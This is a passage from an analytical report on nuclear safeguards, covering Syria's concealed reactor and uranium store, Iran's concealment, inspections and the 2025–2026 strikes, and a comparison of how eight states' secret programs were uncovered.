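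The Board sent the case to the Security Council, and not just for information, as it had with Romania's and Libya's. The Council imposed no penalty. Russia and China, which have vetoes there, had voted against the Board's resolution. By then an uprising against Assad was turning into a civil war, and the case drew almost no attention. The IAEA lists no Board reports on Syria between September 2014 and September 2023.

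### The missing fuel

The reactor was so close to completion that its fuel should have been ready, but nobody could say where it was. In January 2013 Israeli and Western sources told reporters that Syria was hiding about 50 tonnes of uranium. Hibbs (2013), in *Assad's Uranium Inventory*, guessed that the sources meant Marj as-Sultan near Damascus, one of the three related sites, but knew of nobody who had clearly identified fuel there. The evidence for that site was indirect. NTI's *Marj as-Sultan Uranium Conversion Facility* recounts that a German newspaper had published pictures, believed to show the site's interior, of equipment common in uranium processing plants. By mid-2015 Islamic State held the ruins of the reactor, and Albright (2015), in *Will ISIS Gain Control of Syria's Nuclear Assets?*, still listed the 50 tonnes as an allegation.

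Assad's government let inspectors take samples at the three related sites in 2024. At one, they found particles of processed natural uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). Some of the particles were consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step toward fuel. Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and in June 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, gave the agency unrestricted access to the three sites and the reactor.

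The uranium was at a different location, which Israel called Site 99. Israel had been watching the site and bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell to stop anyone getting in. Axios' *U.S. brokers secret deal on clandestine Syrian nuclear site* (2026) describes more than a year of talks between Washington and Israel about what to do with the site. When American officials finally raised the matter with the new Syrian government, the Syrians said they had not known the site held nuclear material. In the summer of 2026, Israel detected movement nearby and suspected that the Syrians were trying to reach the material. Washington asked Israel to hold off and brought in the IAEA.

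On 17 July Syria wrote to the IAEA about an undeclared site and invited inspectors to see it. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, went there in August with a team of senior inspectors. He told reporters that they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the uranium (Liechtenstein 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, Associated Press). The site, outside Damascus, was apparently Site 99. Inspectors also saw a store holding large quantities of graphite. At Deir ez-Zor, Syrian workers were digging out the reactor's cooling system.

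The agency sent its conclusions to member states on 1 September. *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (AP, 2026) and *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, Agence France-Presse, 2026) give the main findings.

| Subject | What the IAEA could say in 2011 | What it reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Building at Deir ez-Zor | Very likely a reactor | A graphite reactor under construction, "almost completed" in Grossi's words |
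| Three related sites | Nothing about their purpose | One for uranium conversion or fuel fabrication, one for storing construction material, and one for storage and planned reprocessing |
| Uranium | Particles of unknown origin | About 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them as fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste |

Syria had hidden more than seven significant quantities of natural uranium, or over 70 tonnes. The similar reactor at Yongbyon holds about 50 tonnes, which suggests that the rods were a first load of fuel for the bombed Syrian reactor. The IAEA also established that Syria had made the fuel itself at a plant it never declared.

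In 2008 American officials were surer that Syria had built a reactor than that the reactor was for weapons, because they had no evidence of a plant to extract the plutonium. Given the mention of reprocessing, Syria had evidently planned one. Grossi said that intentions "cannot be judged", but Syria had no use for separated plutonium in power reactors, so it had few reasons other than weapons to want it.

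### Closing the case

Syria filed the accounting reports and design information that Assad's government had withheld. On 9 September the Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia submitted the resolution, according to *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026). The uranium remains in Syria, monitored by the agency's cameras, although American officials told Axios in August that they expected it to be removed by the end of the year.

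Some questions remained unanswered after the vote. *UK Statement to the September 2026 IAEA Board of Governors* (Farrey, 2026) asked for further reporting on where the uranium came from and urged Syria to adopt an Additional Protocol. The plant at Homs is unlikely to be the main source, since inspectors who visited it in 2004 saw only some hundreds of kilograms of uranium concentrate. Grossi said he had no instruction to pursue the North Korean connection. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) quotes a complaint from the Institute for Science and International Security that the findings did not supply the missing information about reprocessing or North Korea's role. Nobody has published when Syria made the rods or who guarded them during the civil war.

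### Why it took nineteen years

The raid exposed the reactor in 2007, but the fuel plant's role, the reprocessing plans and the uranium itself stayed hidden from inspectors until 2025 or 2026. Uranium metal is so dense that 73 tonnes would fill less than four cubic meters, about the load space of a small van. Boxes and the rods' metal casing take up more room, but a few basement rooms could still hold everything. Natural uranium is only weakly radioactive, and storing it requires no cooling water or heavy power supply. A reactor needs a river or a cooling tower, but a fuel workshop can look like any other factory from above, and a walled-up store may not be visible at all.

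After Syria let inspectors in, swipe samples revealed uranium at one of the related sites. But the uranium store was not among the sites that foreign governments had named to the IAEA, although Israel and the United States knew about it by then. Apparently, neither country told the agency about the store for at least a year and a half after Israel bombed its entrances.

Their knowledge was also incomplete. An American official told Axios that the contents were uranium concentrate and "leftovers" from the reactor project, but inspectors found a stock of finished fuel.

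### Striking before informing the inspectors

ElBaradei deplored the withholding of the information and said that Israel's use of force in the raid undermined "the due process of verification" (*Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, 2008). He later accused Israel of violating international law. The Board noted in its 2011 resolution that his successor had expressed similar regret.

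The raid also destroyed evidence. If inspectors had been given the Mossad's photographs before the raid in 2007, they could have asked to see the building, and a single visit would probably have settled whether it held a reactor. Afterwards they had to infer its purpose from pipes and uranium particles. Syria could point to the false American claims about Iraq, and other governments had reason to be wary of intelligence they could not check.

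Supporters of the raid doubt that inspectors would have got inside. *ElBaradei Responds*, published in Commentary soon after ElBaradei's statement, argued that an agency that had failed to stop Iran or North Korea, and had known nothing of Libya's purchases, had little standing to complain. Syria later stalled the inspectors much as North Korea had, and the Security Council did nothing when the Board referred the case. Warning Syria would also have alerted its air defenses and given it time to start the reactor, after which an attack would have been far more dangerous. The fuel found in 2026 strengthens this argument if Syria had made the rods by September 2007, but nobody has established that.

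Bush proposed exposing the reactor publicly instead of bombing it. Syria could not have moved it, and photographs of the interior would have made it hard to justify refusing inspectors. Exposure might still have failed, since it depended on Syria backing down before the reactor started. Israel's fear of delay was reasonable given what it knew at the time. Iraq pursued a larger secret program after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor, but inspectors have reported no sign that Syria tried to build another reactor.

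Israel left the uranium behind. Yadlin said the planners had concentrated on the main building because any uranium would lose its value once the reactor was gone. That was largely true for Syria, which had no known enrichment plant. But no inspectors monitored the stock during the thirteen years of civil war that followed, and Hibbs thought it plausible that one side or the other might ship it to Iran.

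The silence after the raid is harder to justify than the raid. Surprise no longer mattered once the building was destroyed, and inspectors who arrived that September with the intelligence could have asked to see the debris before Syria buried it. Israel had a reason to avoid a public announcement, since humiliating Assad might have pushed him to retaliate, but it could have told the agency in confidence. Instead the agency received the information after Syria had cleared the site, and Assad's government was able to deny until its fall that the building had been a reactor.

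## Iran: partial disclosure, inspections and war

Iran admitted to much of its secret nuclear work within fifteen months of the work's exposure in 2002, whereas Assad's government in Syria denied until its fall that it had a secret reactor. From 2016 to 2021 Iran accepted the most thorough inspections of any country, but it has never admitted to working on a bomb. In the autumn of 2026, inspectors had counted the uranium that Syria had hidden but still did not know where Iran kept a stock of highly enriched uranium large enough for about ten weapons.

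### Eighteen years of secret work

Iran's safeguards agreement took effect in May 1974, when the Shah was planning a large nuclear power industry. The 1979 revolution and the war with Iraq stopped most of that work. Iran began developing centrifuges in secret in 1985 and bought drawings and parts from the Khan network in 1987.

In 1991 Iran imported 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds from China without telling the IAEA. They contained only about 1.3 tonnes of natural uranium, or 13% of a significant quantity, but a tonne of the shipment was uranium hexafluoride, which Iranian engineers could use to test their centrifuges. They ran these tests between 1999 and 2002 at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, and enriched some of the gas to 1.2%. Other scientists experimented with laser enrichment, and a team at a declared laboratory in Tehran separated a little plutonium.

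On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington about two large sites that Iran had not declared. One, near Arak, was to produce heavy water for a type of reactor well suited to making plutonium. The other, at Natanz, proved to be an enrichment plant. When Mohamed ElBaradei visited it in February 2003, workers had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 centrifuges planned for a pilot plant, and were building underground halls for over 50,000 more. At 0.75 to 1 SWU a year each, the centrifuges planned for the halls could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for seven to nine bombs a year, or met less than half the enrichment needs of one large power reactor. The plant's size therefore did not show whether it was meant for weapons or reactor fuel.

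Iran broke the rules by testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium, but not by building Natanz in secret, because it still followed the old version of Code 3.1 and had not yet brought uranium to the site. Iranian officials said they had developed the centrifuges from published information and computer simulations, but the agency's experts did not believe anyone could get so far without uranium gas. Inspectors also noticed that 1.9 kilograms of the uranium hexafluoride from 1991 was missing, which Iran blamed on leaking valves.

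In February 2003 IAEA inspectors asked to visit Kalaye Electric. Iran let them into part of the workshop in March and the rest in May, but refused to let them take samples until August. By then workers had extensively renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match any material Iran had declared. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with the missing uranium hexafluoride gas.

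The IAEA reported in November 2003 that Iran had worked on centrifuges for 18 years and on laser enrichment for 12 without telling the agency. It had no evidence that this work belonged to a weapons program, but said that after so much concealment it would need time before it could conclude that the program was peaceful.

The highly enriched particles had caused the most alarm, but most turned out to be contamination. Parts that Pakistan supplied for comparison in 2005 largely supported Iran's claim that the particles had arrived on imported equipment. The missing 1.9 kilograms of gas was better evidence of what Iran had done, although it was only natural uranium.

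### The 2005 finding and Fordow

The Board of Governors had given Iran until the end of October 2003 to explain its nuclear activities. Days before the deadline, Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, which it applied from December without ratifying. Inspectors then found further omissions, including drawings of a more advanced centrifuge. In August 2005 Iran resumed converting uranium at Isfahan, and on 24 September the Board found it in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions.

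The agency had described most of these breaches almost two years earlier. The Board held off while the European talks seemed to be working and did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006. In response, Iran stopped applying the protocol, and inspectors lost much of their access. In April Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to 3.5% in a cascade of 164 centrifuges. The Security Council demanded that it stop. When Iran refused, the Council imposed a series of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran kept adding centrifuges throughout.

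On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, France and Britain revealed that their intelligence services had been watching the site, which was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. American officials believed that Iran had declared the plant only because it had learned that Western intelligence knew about it.

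Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. With first-generation machines, it could have supplied roughly 3% of the enrichment that a large power reactor needs each year, but it could have made enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb in seven to ten months if it started with uranium already enriched to 4%. Iran said the plant was a backup in case Natanz was bombed. That fear was reasonable, but it does not explain why Iran kept the plant secret from inspectors. Iran argued that the old Code 3.1 did not yet require it to report the site, though the IAEA had never accepted Iran's return to that version.

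### Evidence of work on a bomb

In 2005 the United States gave the IAEA more than a thousand pages of documents that it said came from inside an Iranian weapons project. Iran called them forgeries. Two years later American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons program in the autumn of 2003.

The agency published its evidence in November 2011, drawing on information from more than ten governments, its own inspections and interviews with members of the Khan network. It described detonators suited to a nuclear device, experiments in setting off a hemisphere of explosive at many points at once, computer models of an exploding core, and studies of how to fit a new payload into the nose of the Shahab-3 missile. It considered the information credible overall and concluded that Iran had run a structured program, called the AMAD Plan in the documents, until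 the end of 2003, and that some of the work might have continued.

Little of this work required uranium, so inspectors had few particles to look for. One exception was at the Parchin military base, where the agency believed that Iran had installed a large steel chamber for explosive tests. The agency asked to visit the building in early 2012, but Iran refused for more than three years, while satellite images showed workers demolishing structures and moving earth. In September 2015 Iranian staff took samples there under the agency's supervision, and laboratories found two particles of processed natural uranium. The agency reported that the demolition and earthmoving had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened at the site.

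In its final assessment, in December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 to develop the means to build a bomb, and had done some related work until 2009. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. The Board then closed the file, although Iran had left several questions unanswered. The powers that had just negotiated the JCPOA wanted the matter closed, and the agency's access under the deal depended on Iran's cooperation.

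In January 2018, agents of Israel's Mossad broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large part of the project's archive. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said on 30 April that they had taken 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs. The papers included plans for five warheads and showed that Iran had first intended Fordow to make weapons-grade uranium for them. This made the old project look more ambitious than the agency's 2015 assessment had suggested. But most of the papers dated from before the end of 2003, and they did not establish that Iran was still trying to build a bomb. Iran may have stored the files carefully so that it could resume the work, or as ordinary record-keeping.

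### What the JCPOA let inspectors see

The JCPOA took effect in January 2016. Iran agreed to resume applying the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1, and accepted measures that no other country had. Inspectors could monitor its uranium ore concentrate for 25 years, and its production and stocks of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows (the flexible joints between rotor sections) for 20 years.

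These measures targeted sneakout. To supply a secret enrichment plant, Iran would have had to divert uranium or rotors from monitored sites, or build a secret mine, conversion plant and rotor workshop. Each extra site would have given inspectors or intelligence services another chance to detect the effort.

At Natanz, instruments on the pipes measured the enrichment level continuously, so inspectors did not have to wait for laboratory results, and they could visit the plant every day. Iran needed approval through a special channel to import dual-use equipment, a category the Additional Protocol had left out. The deal also prohibited specific kinds of weapons research, such as simulating nuclear explosions on computers, even if no nuclear material was involved. In March 2018 Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, said his inspectors were spending 3,000 days a year in Iran. In 2025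 the IAEA estimated that verifying the deal and the protocol there cost €10.4 million a year, about 7% of its regular safeguards budget.

The most disputed term concerned undeclared sites. If the agency asked to visit one and Iran objected, the two sides had 14 days to reach an agreement. If they could not, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to decide, and Iran had three more to comply. A decision needed five votes, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could overrule Iran, Russia and China.

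Critics complained that these 24 days gave Iran time to clean up. Supporters answered that uranium is very hard to remove completely, and samples from Kalaye Electric did reveal enrichment there after six months of delay and renovation. But at Lavisan-Shian, a military research center in Tehran, Iran razed the buildings and took away soil, and the agency's samples in June 2004 contained no sign of nuclear material. That cleanup took much longer than 24 days, but 24 days would have been more than enough to remove computers or equipment for testing explosives.

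### How access shrank

US President Donald Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that its limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles. The IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits, except for two brief periods when it held slightly too much heavy water. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, hoping that Europe would make up for the lost trade, and then began to exceed them in steps.

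Inspectors still had access in November 2020, when a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the former head of the AMAD Plan. Iran blamed Israel, and the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring higher enrichment and an end to the extra inspections unless sanctions were lifted. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, modified Code 3.1 and the JCPOA's monitoring terms. In April, after sabotage at Natanz, it began enriching uranium to 60%.

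For a while the agency's cameras kept recording in the centrifuge workshops, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over if the deal was revived. In 2022, Iran rejected a draft agreement to restore the deal, according to USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*. That June, after the Board criticized Iran, it removed 27 cameras.

| | JCPOA in force, 2016 to February 2021 | February 2021 to June 2025 | Late 2026 |
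|---|---|---|---|
| Declared enrichment plants | Visits as often as daily, continuous measurement | Regular inspections | No access |
| Centrifuge workshops | Continuous monitoring | No access for inspectors | No access |
| Undeclared places | Visits at short notice | No right to short-notice visits | No visits |
| New plants | Design due when Iran decided to build | Iran gave early notice only if it chose to | Location of the Isfahan plant unknown |
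| Uranium enriched to 60% | None produced | Counted regularly | Unaccounted for |

Ordinary safeguards still worked at the declared plants. In January 2023 inspectors took samples at Fordow that contained particles enriched to 83.7%, well above the declared level. Iran attributed them to fluctuations during a change in how it ran the centrifuges, and after further checks the agency had no more questions. But the agency could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran was making, so it could not rule out that some had gone elsewhere.

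### Uranium at undeclared sites

The Israeli raid on the archive also led to an investigation that lasted more than six years. In September 2018 Netanyahu said that a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran, held nuclear equipment. Inspectors went there in February 2019, after trucks had removed much of the contents, and found particles of processed natural uranium.

The agency then asked to visit two more sites, at Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused for months, then agreed on 26 August 2020. In September, Crisis Group reported that inspectors had used the Additional Protocol to enter one site and take environmental samples, and would visit the other later that month. Inspectors found uranium at both. If Iran had refused access until the following February, the agency would no longer have had the right of entry under the protocol.

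In May 2025 the agency concluded that Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. It also concluded that Iran had kept material or heavily contaminated equipment from the program at Turquzabad until 2018. Iran denied having had undeclared nuclear material at any of these places.

The value of pursuing twenty-year-old activities was disputed. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, noted that the Board had closed the file in 2015 and accused its critics of "selective amnesia" in Najafi (2026), *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*. But the Board closed the file before anyone had sampled Turquzabad, Varamin or Marivan. The agency also has to account for all of a state's nuclear material, however old, and in this case it could not say how much there had been or where it had gone.

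On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The IAEA's summary of the resolution gives two grounds: Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities, and the agency was unable to verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. The second ground repeats the wording of paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153. The Board again put off reporting Iran to the Security Council.

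### The strikes of 2025 and the return of sanctions

On the day of the finding, Iran notified the agency of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to an inspection. The agency planned to send inspectors the next day, but that morning Israel began attacking Iran, including several of its nuclear facilities. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The attacks lasted until 24 June and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating.

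Israel presented the attack as a preemptive strike against an emerging weapon. American intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader had not authorized a return to the old weapons program. Rafael Grossi said after the strikes began that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. The agency's General Conference had declared long before that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities are contrary to the UN Charter, and the Arms Control Association calls the strikes illegal.

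Iran still admitted inspectors when Israel and the United States attacked it, whereas inspectors had not been monitoring the Syrian reactor bombed in 2007. The attacks caused the inspectors to lose track of material they had been counting. By the IAEA's estimate, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the bombing began, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. The agency stopped its work at the start of the attacks and withdrew its inspectors by the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

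Inspectors regained some access. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) says that by the end of February 2026 inspectors had visited every facility that had not been bombed, except an unfinished power plant with no nuclear material. Iran did not give them access to the bombed sites or a report on what had happened to the uranium there.

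Meanwhile, UN sanctions returned under a clause in the JCPOA. The old Security Council resolutions would come back thirty days after a party complained of a serious violation, unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and six resolutions applied again from 28 September. Iran, Russia and China called this legally void and declared the JCPOA over. In November the Board asked Grossi to report on Iran's compliance with the restored resolutions. The same day, Iran ended the Cairo agreement, which it had taken no steps to carry out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

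### The war of 2026

The United States and Iran began talks in Geneva in February 2026, with Grossi advising on verification. On 28 February, two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The IAEA used satellite images to identify damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to the heavy water plant near Arak, and a damaged structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr power reactor.

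Pakistan mediated a ceasefire in April. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections did not resume, and fighting broke out again within weeks. Najafi accused the United States of violating the memorandum. Early in September American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

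The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. In a joint statement published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany noted that the agency's Statute had required this since the finding of June 2025, and that the Board had repeatedly put it off to give Iran time. The delay had gained nothing by then, but the referral was also unlikely to achieve much, because Russia and China had voted against it and could veto any new measures, and the old sanctions were already back in force.

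### What nobody can verify

In November 2026 Grossi told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Bushehr is a power plant of little use to a weapons program.

The agency has confirmed that Iran used to keep uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Satellite images taken before the second war showed regular traffic at the entrance. Grossi said in March that the agency believed a significant share of the most highly enriched uranium was still inside, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026). Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported that the agency and Western governments thought most of the stock had survived the 2025 strikes. These are estimates, because nobody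 outside Iran has counted the uranium since June 2025, although the agency aims to check such material every month.

Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. As hexafluoride, the stock weighs roughly 650 kilograms and would fill about 130 liters as a solid, less than a bathtub. Operators have to keep it in small, separate cylinders to avoid a chain reaction, but a few trucks could carry all of it. Syria's hidden store held more than a hundred times as much uranium by weight.

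The Isfahan plant matters because Iran's stock needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. If the plant had one cascade of 174 modern centrifuges, each producing 5 SWU a year, it could turn part of the stock into a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in less than a month. Making a weapon would take longer. Nobody has shown that the plant has any working machines, and Iranian officials say that damage to Natanz and Fordow has stopped the country's enrichment. The IAEA cannot check this. It does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe that the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. Iran said in February that the plant had come under attack, and it has withheld the design plans.

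### Iran's case and its critics'

Iran claims a right to enrich uranium, and its Foreign Ministry has accused the Board of violating the NPT's guarantee of an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty does not forbid enrichment, and the JCPOA accepted a limited program, so Washington's demand for a permanent end to all enrichment goes beyond both. But Article IV makes the right conditional on the promise not to seek weapons, and the Security Council resolutions restored in 2025 require Iran to stop enriching. Iran's long concealment weakened its claim, because the treaty pairs the right with an obligation to accept safeguards.

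Iran also maintains that it never decided to build a bomb. American intelligence supported this for the years from 2003 to early 2025, and for some of that time Iran had enough material for a weapon without making one. Critics point to its uranium enriched to 60%, which, according to the IAEA, no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has produced and accumulated. Power reactors use uranium enriched to a much lower level, and even Iran's research reactor in Tehran uses only 20%. Iran's government described the higher enrichment as a way to press for sanctions relief. That may well have been the main purpose, but the material was useful for bargaining because it was close to weapons grade. The evidence best fits a government that wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly but had not decided to do so. It may have changed its mind because of the two wars, and outsiders now have much less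 information to judge by.

Najafi argued in September that Iran had not suspended its inspection obligations but was unable to carry them out. He cited the treaty law rules on impossibility and fundamental change of circumstances, and recalled that the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety and had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material in Iran. No government could reasonably send inspectors into tunnels during an air raid, and the attackers bear much of the responsibility for the break in monitoring. The 2025 strikes came a day after Iran had agreed to show inspectors its new plant, and the 2026 strikes came during negotiations.

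Iran has also withheld information that it could have provided without endangering inspectors. In February, between the two wars, the agency offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design in an office in Tehran, and Iran did not take up the offer. A written report on the stock would not have put inspectors at risk either. Iran may be refusing chiefly because it fears telling its enemies what to bomb, since the agency's reports reach the governments on the Board, including the United States. This fear is reasonable, but it would justify withholding information for as long as the United States and Israel threatened to attack.

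In August, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, wanted a protocol for inspecting war-damaged sites before letting anyone in, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026), although the Cairo agreement had already set out procedures for those sites. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a statement published by the UK government, the four Western powers acknowledged the safety concerns but stressed the IAEA's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept inspectors out. Although no diversion had been reported, the agency wrote in November that it could not conclude there had been none, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

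The agency also suggested in November that Iran could restore inspections gradually. President Masoud Pezeshkian had said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider agreement. On 29 November, however, Eslami ruled out inspections as long as Iran was under threat of attack and the agency refused to condemn the strikes, according to Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026). On 7 December he said that the agency had no inspectors in Iran, that Iran's Leader had not authorized talks, and that Iranian engineers would rebuild the damaged installations, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

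## Who uncovered the programs, and how long it took

Outsiders took between three and twenty-five years to learn of the secret nuclear work in Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria, Iran, Romania, South Korea and Egypt. IAEA inspectors got the first clue in three of these countries, but they were never the first to find a full-scale secret plant.

### Eight cases on one scale

These programs grew gradually and came to light in pieces, so comparing them requires rules for counting and dating. Each state counts once, however many sites it hid. A program starts in the earliest year to which published evidence dates secret work, even if the state did not yet have to report that work. A foreign government had good evidence once it could tell what the state was hiding, so general suspicion does not count. A program became public when officials or the press described it openly. The IAEA confirmed a program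 in the year it told its Board that the state had hidden something, or very likely had, even if the agency could not say how much.

| State | Secret work began | Foreign government had good evidence | Public | IAEA confirmed | Source of first clue | How far the program had got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1982 | 1991 | 1991 | 1991 | Defector and reconnaissance photographs | 600 g of uranium enriched to about 4% |
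| North Korea (plutonium) | 1989 | 1992 | 1993 | 1993 | Inspectors' samples | 90 g of plutonium, perhaps several kilograms |
| Libya | 1984 | 2000 | 2003 | 2004 | American and British intelligence | Three small test cascades, the two larger ones unfinished |
| Syria | 2002 | 2007 | 2007 | 2011 | Israeli intelligence | Reactor almost complete |
| Iran | 1985 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | American or Israeli intelligence | Over 100 centrifuges in a pilot plant |
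| Romania | 1985 | None known | 1992 | 1992 | Institute staff and the new government | 100 mg of plutonium |
| South Korea | 1979 | None known | 2004 | 2004 | Inspectors' samples | Under 1 g of plutonium, 200 mg of enriched uranium |
| Egypt | 1990 | None known | 2005 | 2005 | Inspectors reading scientific papers | Small experiments, no plutonium separated |

The median delays, in years from the start of the work, are:

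| Delay until | All eight states | Five larger programs |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign government had good evidence | – | 9 |
| The program became public | 12 | 9 |
| The IAEA confirmed it | 12 | 9 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. Libya's and Syria's programs probably started earlier than the dates used here, since Libya already had a foreign expert working on centrifuges in January 1984 and the 2002 date for Syria marks when it began buying shielding material for its reactor. Iran developed centrifuges for six years before its first known breach, the unreported uranium import of 1991. Counting from that import would reduce the eight-state medians to 10 years for public exposure and 10.5 for confirmation. Western intelligence had also followed Iraq's centrifuge purchases before the Gulf War. If that counts as good evidence from 1988, when German engineers began bringing designs to Baghdad,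 the median time for foreign governments to obtain good evidence falls from nine years to six. The table omits North Korea's enrichment program because its starting date is unknown.

In the five larger programs, a median of only one year passed between a foreign government's first good evidence and publicity, and a median of two years between that evidence and the IAEA's confirmation. Most of the delay came earlier, before anyone outside knew about the programs. North Korea's delay was the shortest because inspectors arrived in May 1992 and doubted its declaration by July.

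### Who found what

Inspectors were most successful when they had material to sample. They found that dust and waste at Yongbyon did not match North Korea's account, and they uncovered South Korea's plutonium experiment from two particles in a hot cell. In Egypt, they started from published papers. All three discoveries concerned work at places the state had declared or written about. Elsewhere, inspectors were more useful for testing what others had found, as at Tarmiya in Iraq and the Kalaye workshop in Tehran.

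Intelligence services found the undeclared plants in Libya, Syria and probably Iran. They also tracked movements in and out of the mountain at Fordow before Iran reported the plant there. They can follow a big construction site or a stream of foreign purchases much more easily than they can find a store of nuclear material. The National Academies committee noted that a house-sized building could hold material for hundreds of weapons, and that the material's radiation is easy to shield and detectable only within about 100 meters. It concluded that the surest way to find such a store is through a person who knows about it.

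Iraq is the best example of what defectors can reveal. An engineer who fled in 1991 explained the magnets, and Hussein Kamel's defection in 1995 frightened the government into handing over its papers. But Khidir Hamza, who had been out of the country for eight years, gave alarming testimony in 2002 that was wrong. A source still working inside a program is better placed. According to Hvylya's summary of a New Yorker article, the CIA persuaded an Iranian scientist with access to Natanz to cooperate, then asked him to return to Iran instead of bringing him to the United States. Gary Samore told the magazine that American negotiators felt confident the 2015 deal covered all of Iran's enrichment because the CIA had such a thorough picture.

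The National Academies committee also discussed "societal verification", in which states would make it a crime to take part in banned work, require citizens to report such work to an international body and protect people who reported it. None of the eight cases began with a citizen going to the IAEA. In Romania, institute staff found the plutonium, but a new government, which had just replaced the one responsible, told the agency.

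New governments are unusually good sources because they can blame their predecessors. Governments that were responsible for the programs mostly admitted what others could already prove. Libya admitted more as its visitors showed it more evidence, and American officials believed that Iran declared Fordow only after learning that Western intelligence knew of it. South Korea's disclosure of its laser work is a partial exception, because inspectors had asked about the laser center but nobody had shown that it used uranium.

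### Where did the NCRI get its information?

Popular accounts often credit the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition group, with exposing Iran's nuclear program when it named Natanz and Arak at a press conference in August 2002. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012) write in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006* that the group's spokesman also described the front companies behind the two sites.

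Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, argued in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) that the NCRI was passing on second-hand information. He relied on a December 2002 trade newsletter article by Mark Hibbs. Hibbs reported that American analysts had been growing more certain about both sites for about a year, using satellite images and purchasing records. Around the middle of 2002, the United States gave the IAEA the coordinates, and a handful of staff in Vienna began examining commercial photographs. ElBaradei confirmed the timing. Lewis added that the NCRI had wrongly described Natanz as a plant for producing nuclear fuel.

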